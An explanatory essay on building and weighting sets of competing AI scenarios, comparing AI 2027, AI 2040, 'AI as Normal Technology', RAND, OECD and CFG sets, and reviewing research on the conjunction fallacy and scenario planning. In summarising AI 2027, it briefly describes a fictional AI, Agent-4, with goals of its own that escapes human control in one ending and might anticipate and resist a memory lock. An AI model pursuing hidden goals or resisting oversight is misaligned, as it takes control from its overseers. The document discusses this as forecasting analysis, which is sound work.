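# Building and Weighting Sets of Competing AI Scenarios

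## Scenarios, scenario sets and the AI futures now in circulation

A scenario describes a course of events from the present to some future date that its writer considers possible but not necessarily likely. Intelligence agencies, climate bodies and pandemic-preparedness offices all plan with scenarios because they have to prepare for events that nobody can predict well. In the past few years, several groups have written scenarios about artificial intelligence that describe how soon AI systems might do most of the work that people do, who would control such systems, and how governments might respond. These scenarios contradict each other, so a planner who uses only one prepares for only one future. Planners can instead use a *scenario set*, or ensemble, which contains several deliberately conflicting scenarios about the same subject that are meant to be used together.

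### The basic terms

A *forecast* commits its author to a date or a probability. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a US Senate subcommittee that there is about a 50% chance that AI companies will have automated the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. A forecast of this kind leaves open how the automation would come about and what would follow, which a scenario writer has to fill in.

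A *driver* is a factor whose value distinguishes one future from another. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, leads with two. The first is speed, meaning whether AI-automated research leads quickly to autonomous, general-purpose agents or progress levels off into narrower tools. The second is concentration, meaning whether a single dominant actor or many competing ones develop the most advanced AI. The paper uses these and some other factors to build a set of five scenarios, ranging from a new "AI winter" (a collapse of funding and interest) to an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement.

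A *branch* is an alternative ending that shares its premises with another scenario. In CFG's scenario "Big AI", a few companies come to control very capable AI agents. In one ending, the agents drive growth and leave workers behind. In the other, the companies become too strong even for governments to challenge.

A *rival scenario* starts from different premises about how the world works. "Plateau", from the same set, is a rival to "Big AI". "Big AI" assumes that computing power is the key to progress, whereas "Plateau" assumes that AI companies have used up the good training data on the internet, after which more computing power helps very little. No government or company can decide which assumption is true.

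### One story with two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025), published on 3 April 2025, is a single, highly detailed story. Kokotajlo wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it engaging. They drew on trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They called the result their best guess and said they aimed for predictive accuracy, so it is a forecast as well as a scenario.

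AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors trail it by three to nine months. The AI agents of 2025 are impressive in demonstrations but bungle real tasks. OpenBrain then trains Agent-1 with 4 × 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, 200 times as many as GPT-4 took, and uses each AI system to speed up research on its successor. AI 2027 forecasts that this intelligence explosion will take only about a year and end in superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best people at everything. Most of the explosion happens out of public view, before AI has spread far through the economy.

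AI 2027 splits into two endings when the company OpenBrain finds that Agent-4, one of its later AI systems, has goals of its own. In the "race" ending, the company continues anyway and the AI achieves its goals. In the "slowdown" ending, a committee locks the memory that the copies of Agent-4 share, and people regain control. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the race ending first, without aiming for any particular outcome. They added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome from "roughly the same premises". The slowdown ending may be the less plausible one. Wei Dai, a reader, asked why Agent-4 would let anyone lock the memory when it could see the move coming. Kokotajlo thought this was a good objection and offered several possible answers, including that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but bad at company politics. He also accepted that readers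 could take it as an objection to the slowdown ending.

The title *AI 2027* has also caused trouble. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. The median is the year by which half of the probability has accumulated, and it falls later than the mode when long delays are quite possible but much earlier arrival is not. A few weeks after publication, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* had already explained why a most-likely story tends to place events too early. Suppose three disruptions, a stock market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest, each have a 30% chance of happening. A story that follows the most likely outcome at each step leaves out all three, even though the chance that none of them happens is only about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 ×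 0.7) if they are independent.

Most of the same people published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026 (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). It describes what they think should happen, not what they think will happen. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, when it would have arrived if the two governments had not acted. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* website compares this plan with four others, labelled B, C, D and S, which represent the main ways the US could respond or fail to respond.

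The deal is a recommendation that its writers do not expect to be adopted, while the effects that follow from it are predictions. They wrote the plan as a story to test it by what they call scenario scrutiny, the idea that a policy is probably weaker than it sounds if nobody can write a detailed and plausible account of it succeeding. Readers can take this scrutiny further. One commenter, Csaba Tóth, pointed out that the plan needs political leaders to have adopted the AI safety community's view of the problem by about 2028, and that it has no path in which the US government takes over the AI companies.

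*AI 2040* has a different purpose from *AI 2027* but keeps its picture of the world. In both, companies can probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years, and an unchecked race ends in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Because only the governments' choices change, *AI 2040* is closer, by the definitions above, to a third branch of *AI 2027* than to a rival scenario.

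### Rivals in premises

On 15 April 2025, twelve days after *AI 2027*, the Knight First Amendment Institute published a rival view, "AI as Normal Technology" by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton. As the technology publisher O'Reilly summarises it, the paper holds that AI is powerful and important but spreads like other technologies, because integration is costly, organisations resist, regulators and security teams slow things down, staff need training, and real workflows are complicated. On this view, even true artificial general intelligence (AGI) would take decades to spread through the economy. In a debate with Kokotajlo on the podcast Bankless, Narayanan said that in the later stages users have to learn how a new capability fits their work, and then business models, laws and norms have to change, which is the slowest step.

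O'Reilly points out that if AI is about to transform the economy, the companies borrowing hundreds of billions for data centres are making prudent bets, but if AI is a normal technology, their spending resembles the fibre-optic overbuild of 1999. O'Reilly guesses that the outcome will be somewhere in between, with AI advancing quickly in coding and text but staying "normal" in physical work.

The two camps could agree about what AI can do and still disagree about what comes next. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on how slowly a technology spreads from the laboratory into the economy. *AI 2027* replies, in effect, that the decisive events happen inside the laboratory, so slow adoption outside does not delay them. Anton Leicht, a policy writer, attacked the weakest part of that reply, its assumption about funding. He argued that investors and governments are betting on AI and will want to see successful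 deployment before they commit more money. The AI Futures Project answered that private demonstrations would sustain investment for the one year that matters, and cited the $30 billion valuation of Safe Superintelligence, a company that had never made a product. That answer works if the intelligence explosion takes a year, but much less well if it takes five.

Much therefore depends on the length of the explosion, which Steve Newman, another critic, challenged directly. In the scenario, research estimated to take about a hundred years without AI's help is done in a year or so, a speed-up that Newman puts at 250-fold. He invoked Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a share *s* of a job cannot be sped up, the whole job can never go more than 1/*s* times faster. For a 250-fold gain, everything that stays at the old speed must add up to less than 0.4% of the work. Newman thinks that at least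 one bottleneck will remain. Ryan Greenblatt, later a co-author of *AI 2040*, replied that no task stays at human speed if AI systems beat the best human researchers at every task. He granted that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still be a real bottleneck, but guessed that far better judgement about which experiments to run might make a fixed amount of computing power more than 100 times as useful. He acknowledged that this guess extrapolates well beyond the range of human skill, and much of the disagreement is about whether it is right.

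*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the policy research organisation RAND, sorts expert opinion on AGI into scaling maximalists, advocates of a paradigm shift and economic sceptics. It splits the advocates of a paradigm shift in two, because their views range from wanting a few better designs to thinking that deep learning, the method behind present AI, will hit fundamental limits. The paper mostly uses AGI to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

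| Group | What its members expect | When | Policy that would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | More computing power and AI-assisted research suffice; AI spreads fast | AGI in the late 2020s to early 2030s | Urgent safety investment |
| Paradigm shift, nearer end | Scaling continues but needs targeted new designs | AGI in the mid-2030s to 2040s | Build capacity steadily and watch key indicators |
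| Paradigm shift, sceptical end | Deep learning runs into fundamental limits | AGI in the 2050s or later | Govern narrow AI; avoid the cost of over-preparing |
| Economic sceptics | Capabilities may come fast; their use spreads slowly | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later | Respond to labour-market effects as they appear |

Sarma and colleagues place *AI 2027* in the first row and cite Narayanan and Kapoor for the last. The rows do not form a single scale from fast to slow, because an economic sceptic can agree with a maximalist about when AGI will arrive and disagree only about its economic effects. Sarma and colleagues also assume that investment and improvement will continue at some rate, and they leave the possibility of a long stagnation largely unexplored.

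Official bodies and institutes have also published scenario sets. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, describes four trajectories to 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The UK Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for 2030, ranging from one in which AI disappoints to one in which advanced systems behave unpredictably. The Centre for Future Generations published the five scenarios described above, each with two endings. The Foresight Institute, a US nonprofit, offers two hopeful pathways to 2035, one built on AI as a controllable tool and the other on decentralised, defensive technology.

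### How far *AI 2027* has led the discussion

There is strong evidence that the story was widely read, though most of it comes from the AI Futures Project itself. The project reported almost a million visitors to the site in the first few weeks, 166,000 views of one long interview, and talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Six weeks after publication, Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo for the *New York Times* in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. The story has also reached people well outside the field. SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, has an entry on it in its resource library, though the entry gives 2021 as the year the project was created.

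Other analysts use *AI 2027* as a point of reference. Sarma and colleagues call it the most detailed public statement of the maximalist position. The Centre for Future Generations sought informal feedback from existing scenario projects, including *AI 2027*, while writing its own set, so the two are not fully independent. The rival camps also respond to each other. The 2025 *Sitemap* of the AI Futures Project's blog lists a post titled "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology" and another on the common ground between the two camps.

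A scenario can dominate debate without being widely believed. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI was about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, and the site sets a lower bar for AGI than many definitions do. RAND gives the maximalists one of four rows.

*AI 2027* has drawn the most public attention and shaped much of the argument, but there is little evidence of official use. Kokotajlo's testimony to the Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 shows that legislators want to hear him, though his spoken statement did not mention *AI 2027*. Vice-President JD Vance told Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the paper by Kokotajlo, an earlier guest of Douthat's. Neither the testimony nor Vance's remark establishes that any government has adopted *AI 2027* as a basis for planning.

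### Two endings or two stories

The two endings of *AI 2027*, race (red) and slowdown (green), depend on the same assumptions, though many of those readers could easily take them for a small scenario set. In both, AI must be able to take over AI research, no bottleneck may hold the speed-up to a small fraction of 250-fold, and investors must pay for a year of mostly hidden work. If Newman is right about the bottleneck, both endings fail. SHRM's entry describes *AI 2027* as offering structured narrative scenarios "rather than" a single prediction, which is close to the reverse of its aim.

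The same point holds in terms of probability. Since each ending requires the premises, and only one ending can happen,

P(race) + P(slowdown) ≤ P(premises).

Someone who gives the premises a 25% probability can give the two endings at most 25% between them. Adding more endings does not raise that limit. The remaining 75% goes to scenarios with different premises, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's. Branches are useful for the narrower question of what a committee's vote or a treaty would change if progress is that fast.

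A publisher's labels do not always show whether two storylines differ in what people choose or in how AI works. CFG presents "A bright winter" and "Decentralised mayhem" as two endings of the "Plateau" scenario. In the first, a huge training run brings only modest gains and the boom collapses. In the second, the same run produces an agent that works reliably over long stretches, although the scenario began from the assumption that AI had hit a hard ceiling. Nobody in the story chooses between these outcomes. The endings differ over how AI works, so they are rival scenarios even though they share a title.

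## How one detailed story shifts judgement, and whether several correct it

The combined probability of two endings can't exceed that of the premises they share, yet a more detailed story often feels more probable. Each plausible detail makes the story easier to picture, but also adds another way for it to be wrong. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, mostly using descriptions of a sentence or two. They have also tested whether considering several futures improves people's judgement, with mixed results.

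### The conjunction fallacy

A conjunction is a claim that two things are both true, and it cannot be more probable than either of them alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

People who rank a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts commit the *conjunction fallacy*. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) demonstrated it with a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, studied philosophy, cares about discrimination and has joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Most participants thought it more probable that Linda was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. Almost everyone ranked the two statements correctly when the psychologists described her only as a 31-year-old woman, so the error came from how well "feminist" fitted the fuller description.

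More often, a scenario becomes plausible because it supplies a cause. In another test, 115 students read about a man drawn at random from a health survey and judged whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. The second option was wrongly chosen by 58%. For a new group, the second option was changed to say that the man had had a heart attack and a different man in the survey was over 55, and only 29% made the same mistake. Heart attacks and men over 55 were as common as before, but one man's age did not help to explain another man's heart attack.

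Tversky and Kahneman then tested professionals, questioning 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were analysts from industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the probability of the same suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland. The geometric mean was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high. In a second pair of questions, the estimate for a 30% fall in American oil consumption rose from 0.22% to 0.36% when the question also mentioned a dramatic rise in oil prices.

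*Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody could have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". The mention of Poland may still have shown the second group a route to a diplomatic break that the first group had not thought of, which would mean the first group's 0.14% was too low. This explanation cannot excuse the heart-attack answers, because those students saw both statements together.

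Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people first answer an easier question, how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and then adjust too little from that answer. They checked this against a version of the health survey that asked for percentages. Students who broke the rule estimated, on average, that 45% of all the men were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. Another group estimated that 59% of the men over 55 had had one. If the first group had simply misread the question as being about men over 55, the two figures would match. The gap suggests that people move their estimate towards the higher figure but don't substitute one for the other.

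Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist and critic of this research, argues that many such errors disappear when people think about frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. The health survey partly supports him. When students were asked for percentages, 65% gave the conjunction the higher figure, compared with 25% when they were asked how many of 100 men fitted each description. Having students first estimate the share of men over 55 also reduced the errors, to 31%. A planner could use both methods by judging the outcome alone before the full story, and by estimating in how many of 100 futures each would happen. Frequencies may help less with events that happen only once, because there is no set of real cases to count.

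### Ten likely steps

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, and that the steps are independent. The chance that all ten happen is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%.

A reader who checks the steps one at a time will find each of them likely and may conclude that the story is likely too. Tversky and Kahneman warned that this leads people to overestimate the chance that a plan will succeed, which requires a series of likely steps, and to underestimate the chance that it will fail, which can happen in many individually unlikely ways. Here the plan fails 89% of the time, even though each step is likely to succeed. *AI 2040: Plan A* also depends on a series of individually likely steps.

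The steps of a good scenario are rarely independent, however. The exact rule multiplies conditional probabilities:

P(all ten) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ given S₁) × … × P(S₁₀ given S₁ to S₉).

Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI research is easy to automate. If it is, each of the ten steps has a 95% chance; if it is not, each has a 35% chance. Each step taken alone is still 80% likely, because 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80. But now the chance of all ten is

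0.75 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.25 × 0.35¹⁰ ≈ 0.45.

The shared cause raises the story's probability from 11% to 45%. If the steps always happened together or not at all, it would be 80%, and it cannot exceed the probability of the least likely step. Dependence can also lower the story's probability. If a treaty makes a race less likely, a story that contains both is less likely than it would be if the two were independent.

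Critics who multiply ten unconditional probabilities can therefore be as wrong as readers who don't multiply at all. In this example, almost all of the 45% comes from futures in which research is easy to automate, so an argument about that premise matters more than ten arguments about the steps. The calculation also treats each step as a broad event, and specifying the month in which it happens or the name of the company would lower the probability further.

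### Imagining an outcome

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even without new information. Around the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some participants to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. He reported in 1978 that people gave better odds to the candidate whose victory they had imagined. The AI Futures Project acknowledges in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* that someone who has written a scenario in great detail may also overestimate its likelihood, because it is easier to picture than scenarios nobody has written.

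Scenarios can also make people more confident in their own forecasts. In 1996 Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek published an experiment in which psychology undergraduates forecast quantities such as world population and Chicago's murder rate five decades ahead. Students who had used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group, according to the literature review in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014).

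Phadnis and colleagues studied whether scenarios also change the judgement of experts making real decisions. They ran three workshops for US transport agencies that needed advice on highways, rail lines, ports and other investments for the next 30 years. In the two workshops that tested single scenarios, the experts, including company executives and government planners, first recommended for or against each investment and stated their confidence. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, keeping the mix of organisations similar across groups. The experts read their scenario, watched a video about it and discussed it. They then divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful each would be in that scenario, and vetoed one to three as wasteful.

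At an ocean port, this morning's work changed 288 of 404 judgements, counting changes in confidence as well as in the recommendation. The changes mostly followed the assigned scenario:

| How the group rated the investment in its scenario | Changed judgements | Share that became more favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 62 | 63% |
| Neither | 156 | 48% |
| Wasteful | 70 | 31% |

The middle row is a rough check on chance, because opinions that the scenario did not push either way rose and fell about equally often. An expert's advice on a rail line depended partly on which scenario the researchers had given them. Some of the pattern may be circular, because the groups that rated the investments included the same experts, and someone who came to favor a project during the discussion would probably both give it points and recommend it afterwards.

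Experts who were certain at the start changed only 19 of 52 judgements. Phadnis and colleagues note that this may be partly an artefact, since a scenario that agrees with fully confident experts cannot make them more confident. These experts may also discount a scenario that contradicts them.

### Splitting an event into parts

*Support theory*, published by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler in 1994, offers an explanation of why descriptions matter so much. On this theory people judge the probability of a description, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Every description has some *support*, written *s*, which is the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

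P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If somebody splits A into two separate parts, A₁ and A₂, that together cover all of it, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Naming the parts reminds people of possibilities that the general description left vague. In one of the original tests, students estimated, on average, a 58% chance that a death in the United States had a natural cause. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the average estimates added up to 73%.

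Suppose, for example, that "AI progress stalls" has a support of 2 for some reader and "AI progress continues" has a support of 6. The reader gives a stall a probability of 2/(2 + 6), or 25%. The scenario set then describes three ways progress could stall: investors withdraw, training data runs out, or governments forbid large training runs. If these have supports of 1.5, 1.5 and 1, their total is 4, and the reader now gives a stall 4/(4 + 6), or 40%, without having learned anything new about AI.

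Whoever divides the future into scenarios influences how probable each one seems, even without stating any probabilities. RAND's classification of expert opinion has one row for scaling maximalists and two for advocates of a paradigm shift. There were good reasons for the split, but it could by itself make a paradigm shift seem more probable.

### Tetlock's experts

Scenario consultants recommend imagining many different futures as a cure for overconfidence. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studied the accuracy of political experts, tried such exercises on them. He asked them to imagine many different futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The economist Bryan Caplan described the experiments in a 2006 Econlib post, republished on Bet On It as *Mind Wide Open*.

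Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%, as they must when exactly one of the outcomes will occur. Afterwards the average total for Canada was 158%. The experts could imagine Quebec seceding, the Maritime provinces staying close to Ontario and Alberta moving closer to the United States, and each story seemed plausible while they were thinking about it. They also raised their probabilities for things that did not happen, so their forecasts became less accurate.

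Tetlock divides experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big theory, and "foxes", who use many ideas without committing firmly to any. Foxes are usually the better forecasters, but Bet On It reports that foxes judging their own specialism made the worst errors in the scenario exercises. They knew enough to make each story convincing and were open-minded enough to take it seriously, while hedgehogs dismissed the odd stories. This makes it harder to choose people to build a scenario set, since curious specialists are the obvious candidates.

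Dividing every number by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100% but would not remove the distortion. Suppose an expert initially gives an 80% chance that Canada holds together and a 20% chance that it breaks up. After the exercise, the expert still gives 80% to holding together but gives the various kinds of break-up a total of 78%. Dividing both by 1.58 yields about 51% and 49%, which leaves the chance of a break-up at more than double the original 20%.

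### Whether a second story helps

Edward Hirt and Keith Markman had better results with alternatives in three experiments published in 1995. They asked people to explain either one or two hypothetical outcomes of an event, and then judge how likely the possible outcomes were. People who explained two were less biased towards what they had explained. The second outcome did not have to be the opposite of the first, because explaining it led people to think of further possibilities on their own. It did have to be plausible, so a rival scenario that readers find silly will probably do little to reduce the influence of the main one, even if it makes the set look balanced.

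Tetlock's result may differ because the task was different. Considering a second explanation gives people a reason to believe the first one less. Tetlock's experts split the future into more and more specific stories, and they evidently still raised some probabilities without lowering others.

Phadnis and colleagues' literature review found only three experiments testing how scenario planning itself affects managerial judgement, all with students. In Kuhn and Sniezek's experiment, confidence rose. In Paul Schoemaker's 1993 experiment, MBA students forecast quantities such as profit margins and market share for strategic problems they had chosen, and gave wider ranges after using scenarios. That suggests lower confidence, but Schoemaker had no control group, and his students knew more about their chosen problems than undergraduates know about the murder rate in 50 years' time. In 2013, Philip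 Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenario planning made people less susceptible to the way a problem was worded. Participants also rated their own decisions as better, which is weak evidence that the decisions were better.

After lunch, participants in the transport workshops considered all the scenarios together. Everyone watched every video, each group explained its votes, and the participants looked for investments that were useful in most scenarios and wasteful in none. By the end of the day, the experts at a state transport department had changed 55% of their judgements since the first questionnaire, and those at the port had changed 69%. Overall confidence hardly changed, with the port's average going from 0.811 to 0.814, because some judgements became firmer while others became weaker.

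Phadnis and colleagues conclude that using several scenarios may not correct experts' overconfidence. Their data cannot show whether the experts were overconfident to begin with, because nobody will know for decades which investments were wise. The study also had no control group, because the agencies' planning needs ruled one out, so it is hard to say how many of the changes would have happened after any day of discussion.

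The third workshop, at a federal transport agency, measured something closer to what planners want. For each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, 27 experts chose among four strategies, ranging from a commitment to specific projects to a general allocation of funds. After they had seen four different futures, the share of answers favouring specific projects, the least flexible strategy, fell from 65% to 50%. The share for the second most flexible strategy rose from 12% to 23%, and for the most flexible from 7% to 11%. The shift makes sense, since seeing different futures gives people a reason to keep options open. The 351 answers are weaker evidence than they appear, because they came from only 27 people and the statistical test treated the before and after answers as independent samples. The questionnaire also identified which strategies were more flexible.

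A much larger experiment did have random assignment, a control group and forecasts that could soon be checked against events. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues (2014) gave volunteers either no training or about 45 minutes of training in scenarios or in probability. The scenario course taught people to generate new futures and use decision trees. The probability course taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

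The forecasters then predicted real events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Mellers and colleagues graded the forecasts by Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (the worst possible). A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not.

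| Training in the first year | Alone, first week | Alone, middle two weeks | Alone, last week | Team, first week | Team, middle two weeks | Team, last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Scenarios | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Over the whole year, forecasters with scenario training did better than those with none, and those with probability training did better still, both by statistically significant margins. The benefit of scenario training was small. It was largest in the first week a question was open, when forecasters had the least information, and had disappeared by the middle weeks. Mellers and colleagues dropped the scenario course in the second year and kept the probability course.

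This is the best evidence that thinking in scenarios can improve accuracy, but the course also warned people against predicting too much change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%, the error Tetlock's experts had made. Any part of the course could have produced the gain. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average, far less than the years or decades that AI scenarios cover.

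Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, later proposed combining the two methods, so that planners write plausible futures and also judge how likely each one is. They did not test the combination in an experiment. The workshops each lasted a day, while companies such as Shell return to their scenarios year after year. Phadnis and colleagues called for long-term studies to find out whether repeated use has a different effect.

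### The case for detail

Detailed scenarios are still useful. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, and objected only to making them the main tool for judging probability. The AI Futures Project defends detail on similar grounds. It argues that under scenario scrutiny, a writer has to say what happens next and can't rely on vague phrases that sound agreeable.

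Calls for democratic, multinational development of AGI, or for beating China to it, become less appealing once somebody has to describe how they would work. The essayist Gwern Branwen asks what the winner would do with a year's lead while China raced to catch up. It might sabotage China's projects, sell China a licence or just enjoy the economic growth, but the goal of winning the race doesn't specify which. Plans to retrain displaced workers have a similar gap if AI can soon do the new jobs too.

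The AI Futures Project also found a flaw in its own plan. In an early version of the story that became *AI 2040*, the United States and China agreed to pause before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. The writers noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, and that much of this technology did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and changed their policy priorities to match. Someone arguing for a treaty in the abstract could easily have missed this timing problem.

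The AI Futures Project admits that writing scenarios has drawbacks. A story follows one path and cannot easily show which parts its writers are sure of. "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" would be awkward in a narrative. Writers may also gloss over the hard parts and then feel that they understand more than they do. The project still holds that scenarios reduce confusion more than abstract arguments do, but it cites no experiment to support this.

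One of its checks is whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests. A reader objected that the check fails for leaders who act on ego or whim, citing President Trump's tariffs. The writers accept that actors do not always follow their interests, but want a scenario to include the reason when they do not.

How good a policy looks also depends on the story used to test it. The AI Futures Project tests a law that would make AI developers liable for harm. It imagines the law in the world of *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain is two months ahead of a Chinese rival and unsure whether its own AI is safe. The law makes little difference there, because a company that fears losing the race or losing control of its AI worries less about lawsuits. The project grants that liability could work if the main danger were criminals misusing AI, since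 courts would still exist to make the company pay.

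## Laying out the possible futures: drivers, combinations and consistency tests

A law that makes little difference in one scenario can work well in another, so planners need more scenarios than the few that come to mind. To generate them, planners can list the drivers, give each a few possible values and combine the values. A combination with one value for each driver is called a *configuration*. It is an outline that a writer still has to turn into a scenario.

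Ten drivers with three possible values each produce 59,049 configurations (3¹⁰), far more than anyone can think through, as Weimer-Jehle (2023) points out in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*. According to *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, a developer must still choose a small number of storylines that cover a broad range of futures, show that each is internally consistent, and leave out no important kind of future. A method that makes one of these tasks easier usually makes another harder.

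### One axis or two

The simplest approach is to vary only one driver. The OECD's four scenarios come close, varying mainly the pace of AI progress. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature, interviewed experts and extrapolated trends for *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. They made the scenarios concrete with the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The figures below are for software engineering at a 50% success rate and start from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

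| Scenario | Assumption about the time horizon | Time horizon in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Stops at twice its current length | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress continues | Doubles at the current rate | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | More than a month |

The lowest figure was out of date almost at once. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), also uses METR's measurements and puts the horizon at about 12 hours in February 2026, the month the OECD published its paper. Hobbs and colleagues had used information up to October 2025. If a set of scenarios has only one driver, a surprise like this can rule out a whole scenario, at least for software.

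The four scenarios also assume that different abilities keep improving at roughly their current relative rates. Hobbs and colleagues relax this assumption with eight variants, two for each scenario. They score nine capabilities, such as language, memory and physical manipulation, from 1 to 5, where 5 is about human level. "Forgetful AI", for instance, is a variant of continued progress in which memory and learning score 3 instead of 4, which also holds back social skills and problem solving. "Simple Robots" has slow progress overall but better physical abilities. The last two variants, AGI and superintelligence, mostly extend the same trend to higher levels of capability.

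In the OECD's set, nearly every other factor appears as a cause of the pace of AI progress. Progress might stall because the technology reaches its limits, investors leave, the public becomes wary or governments intervene. Hobbs and colleagues put these cases in the same scenario because the resulting AI is equally capable, but a government that had stopped progress on purpose would need different advice from one whose AI companies had just gone bankrupt.

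A *two-axis matrix* separates futures a little further, and planners in business and environmental research often use one. They rank the drivers by importance and uncertainty, take the top two, choose two opposite values for each and write a story for each of the four combinations. With the speed and concentration of AI development, the result might look like this:

| | One dominant developer | Many competing developers |
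|---|---|---|
| **AI research automates itself quickly** | One company or state gains a decisive lead | Rivals race with systems they barely understand |
| **Progress levels off** | A monopoly sells useful tools | AI becomes a cheap commodity |

Readers can remember four stories and see at a glance how they differ. But the grid has four boxes whether or not there are four plausible futures. If self-improving AI usually lets the leader pull away, the top right box describes something rare or short-lived, yet it still gets a quarter of the pages. A box can also contain too much. If nine yes/no drivers matter and the grid fixes two, each box contains 2⁷ = 128 configurations, and the writer describes only one. In doing so, the writer settles the other seven drivers, such as whether anybody knows how to make AI safe or whether there is a treaty, perhaps without much thought.

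### Crossing out pairs

*Morphological analysis* lets analysts keep more drivers. They list all the configurations and then compare the drivers' values two at a time in a *consistency table*. They cross out each pair of values that cannot go together and delete every configuration that contains it.

This works because there are usually far fewer pairs of values than configurations. Nine yes/no drivers have 2⁹ = 512 configurations. The drivers form 36 pairs, each with four combinations of values, so the analysts need to make 144 judgements. A single cross rules out a quarter of the configurations, or 128 of them.

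Analysts may cross out a pair of values because it is logically contradictory, seems unlikely, or would not interest the reader. They have to write down which reason applied, because the crossed-out pairs all look the same afterwards. Checking pairs can also miss a contradiction among three values that are compatible two at a time. For example, a country could perhaps have any two of cheap electricity, a ban on coal, and no nuclear or renewable power, but having all three would be difficult.

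### CFG's 512 combinations

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) used morphological analysis to build its five AI scenarios because the method can handle more than two axes. It started with 25 candidate drivers that could change important decisions and narrowed them to nine true-or-false drivers, which it tried to make as causally independent as possible. CFG published its drivers and exclusions, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

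| Driver | True if |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI agents reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps |
| Automated research | AI can make the whole of AI research at least three times as fast |
| Guardrails | Safeguards are sufficient to prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | A known method makes AI share its developer's goals even when people can no longer judge its work |
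| Narrow US margin | The leading US developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Open weights | The public can obtain a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations |
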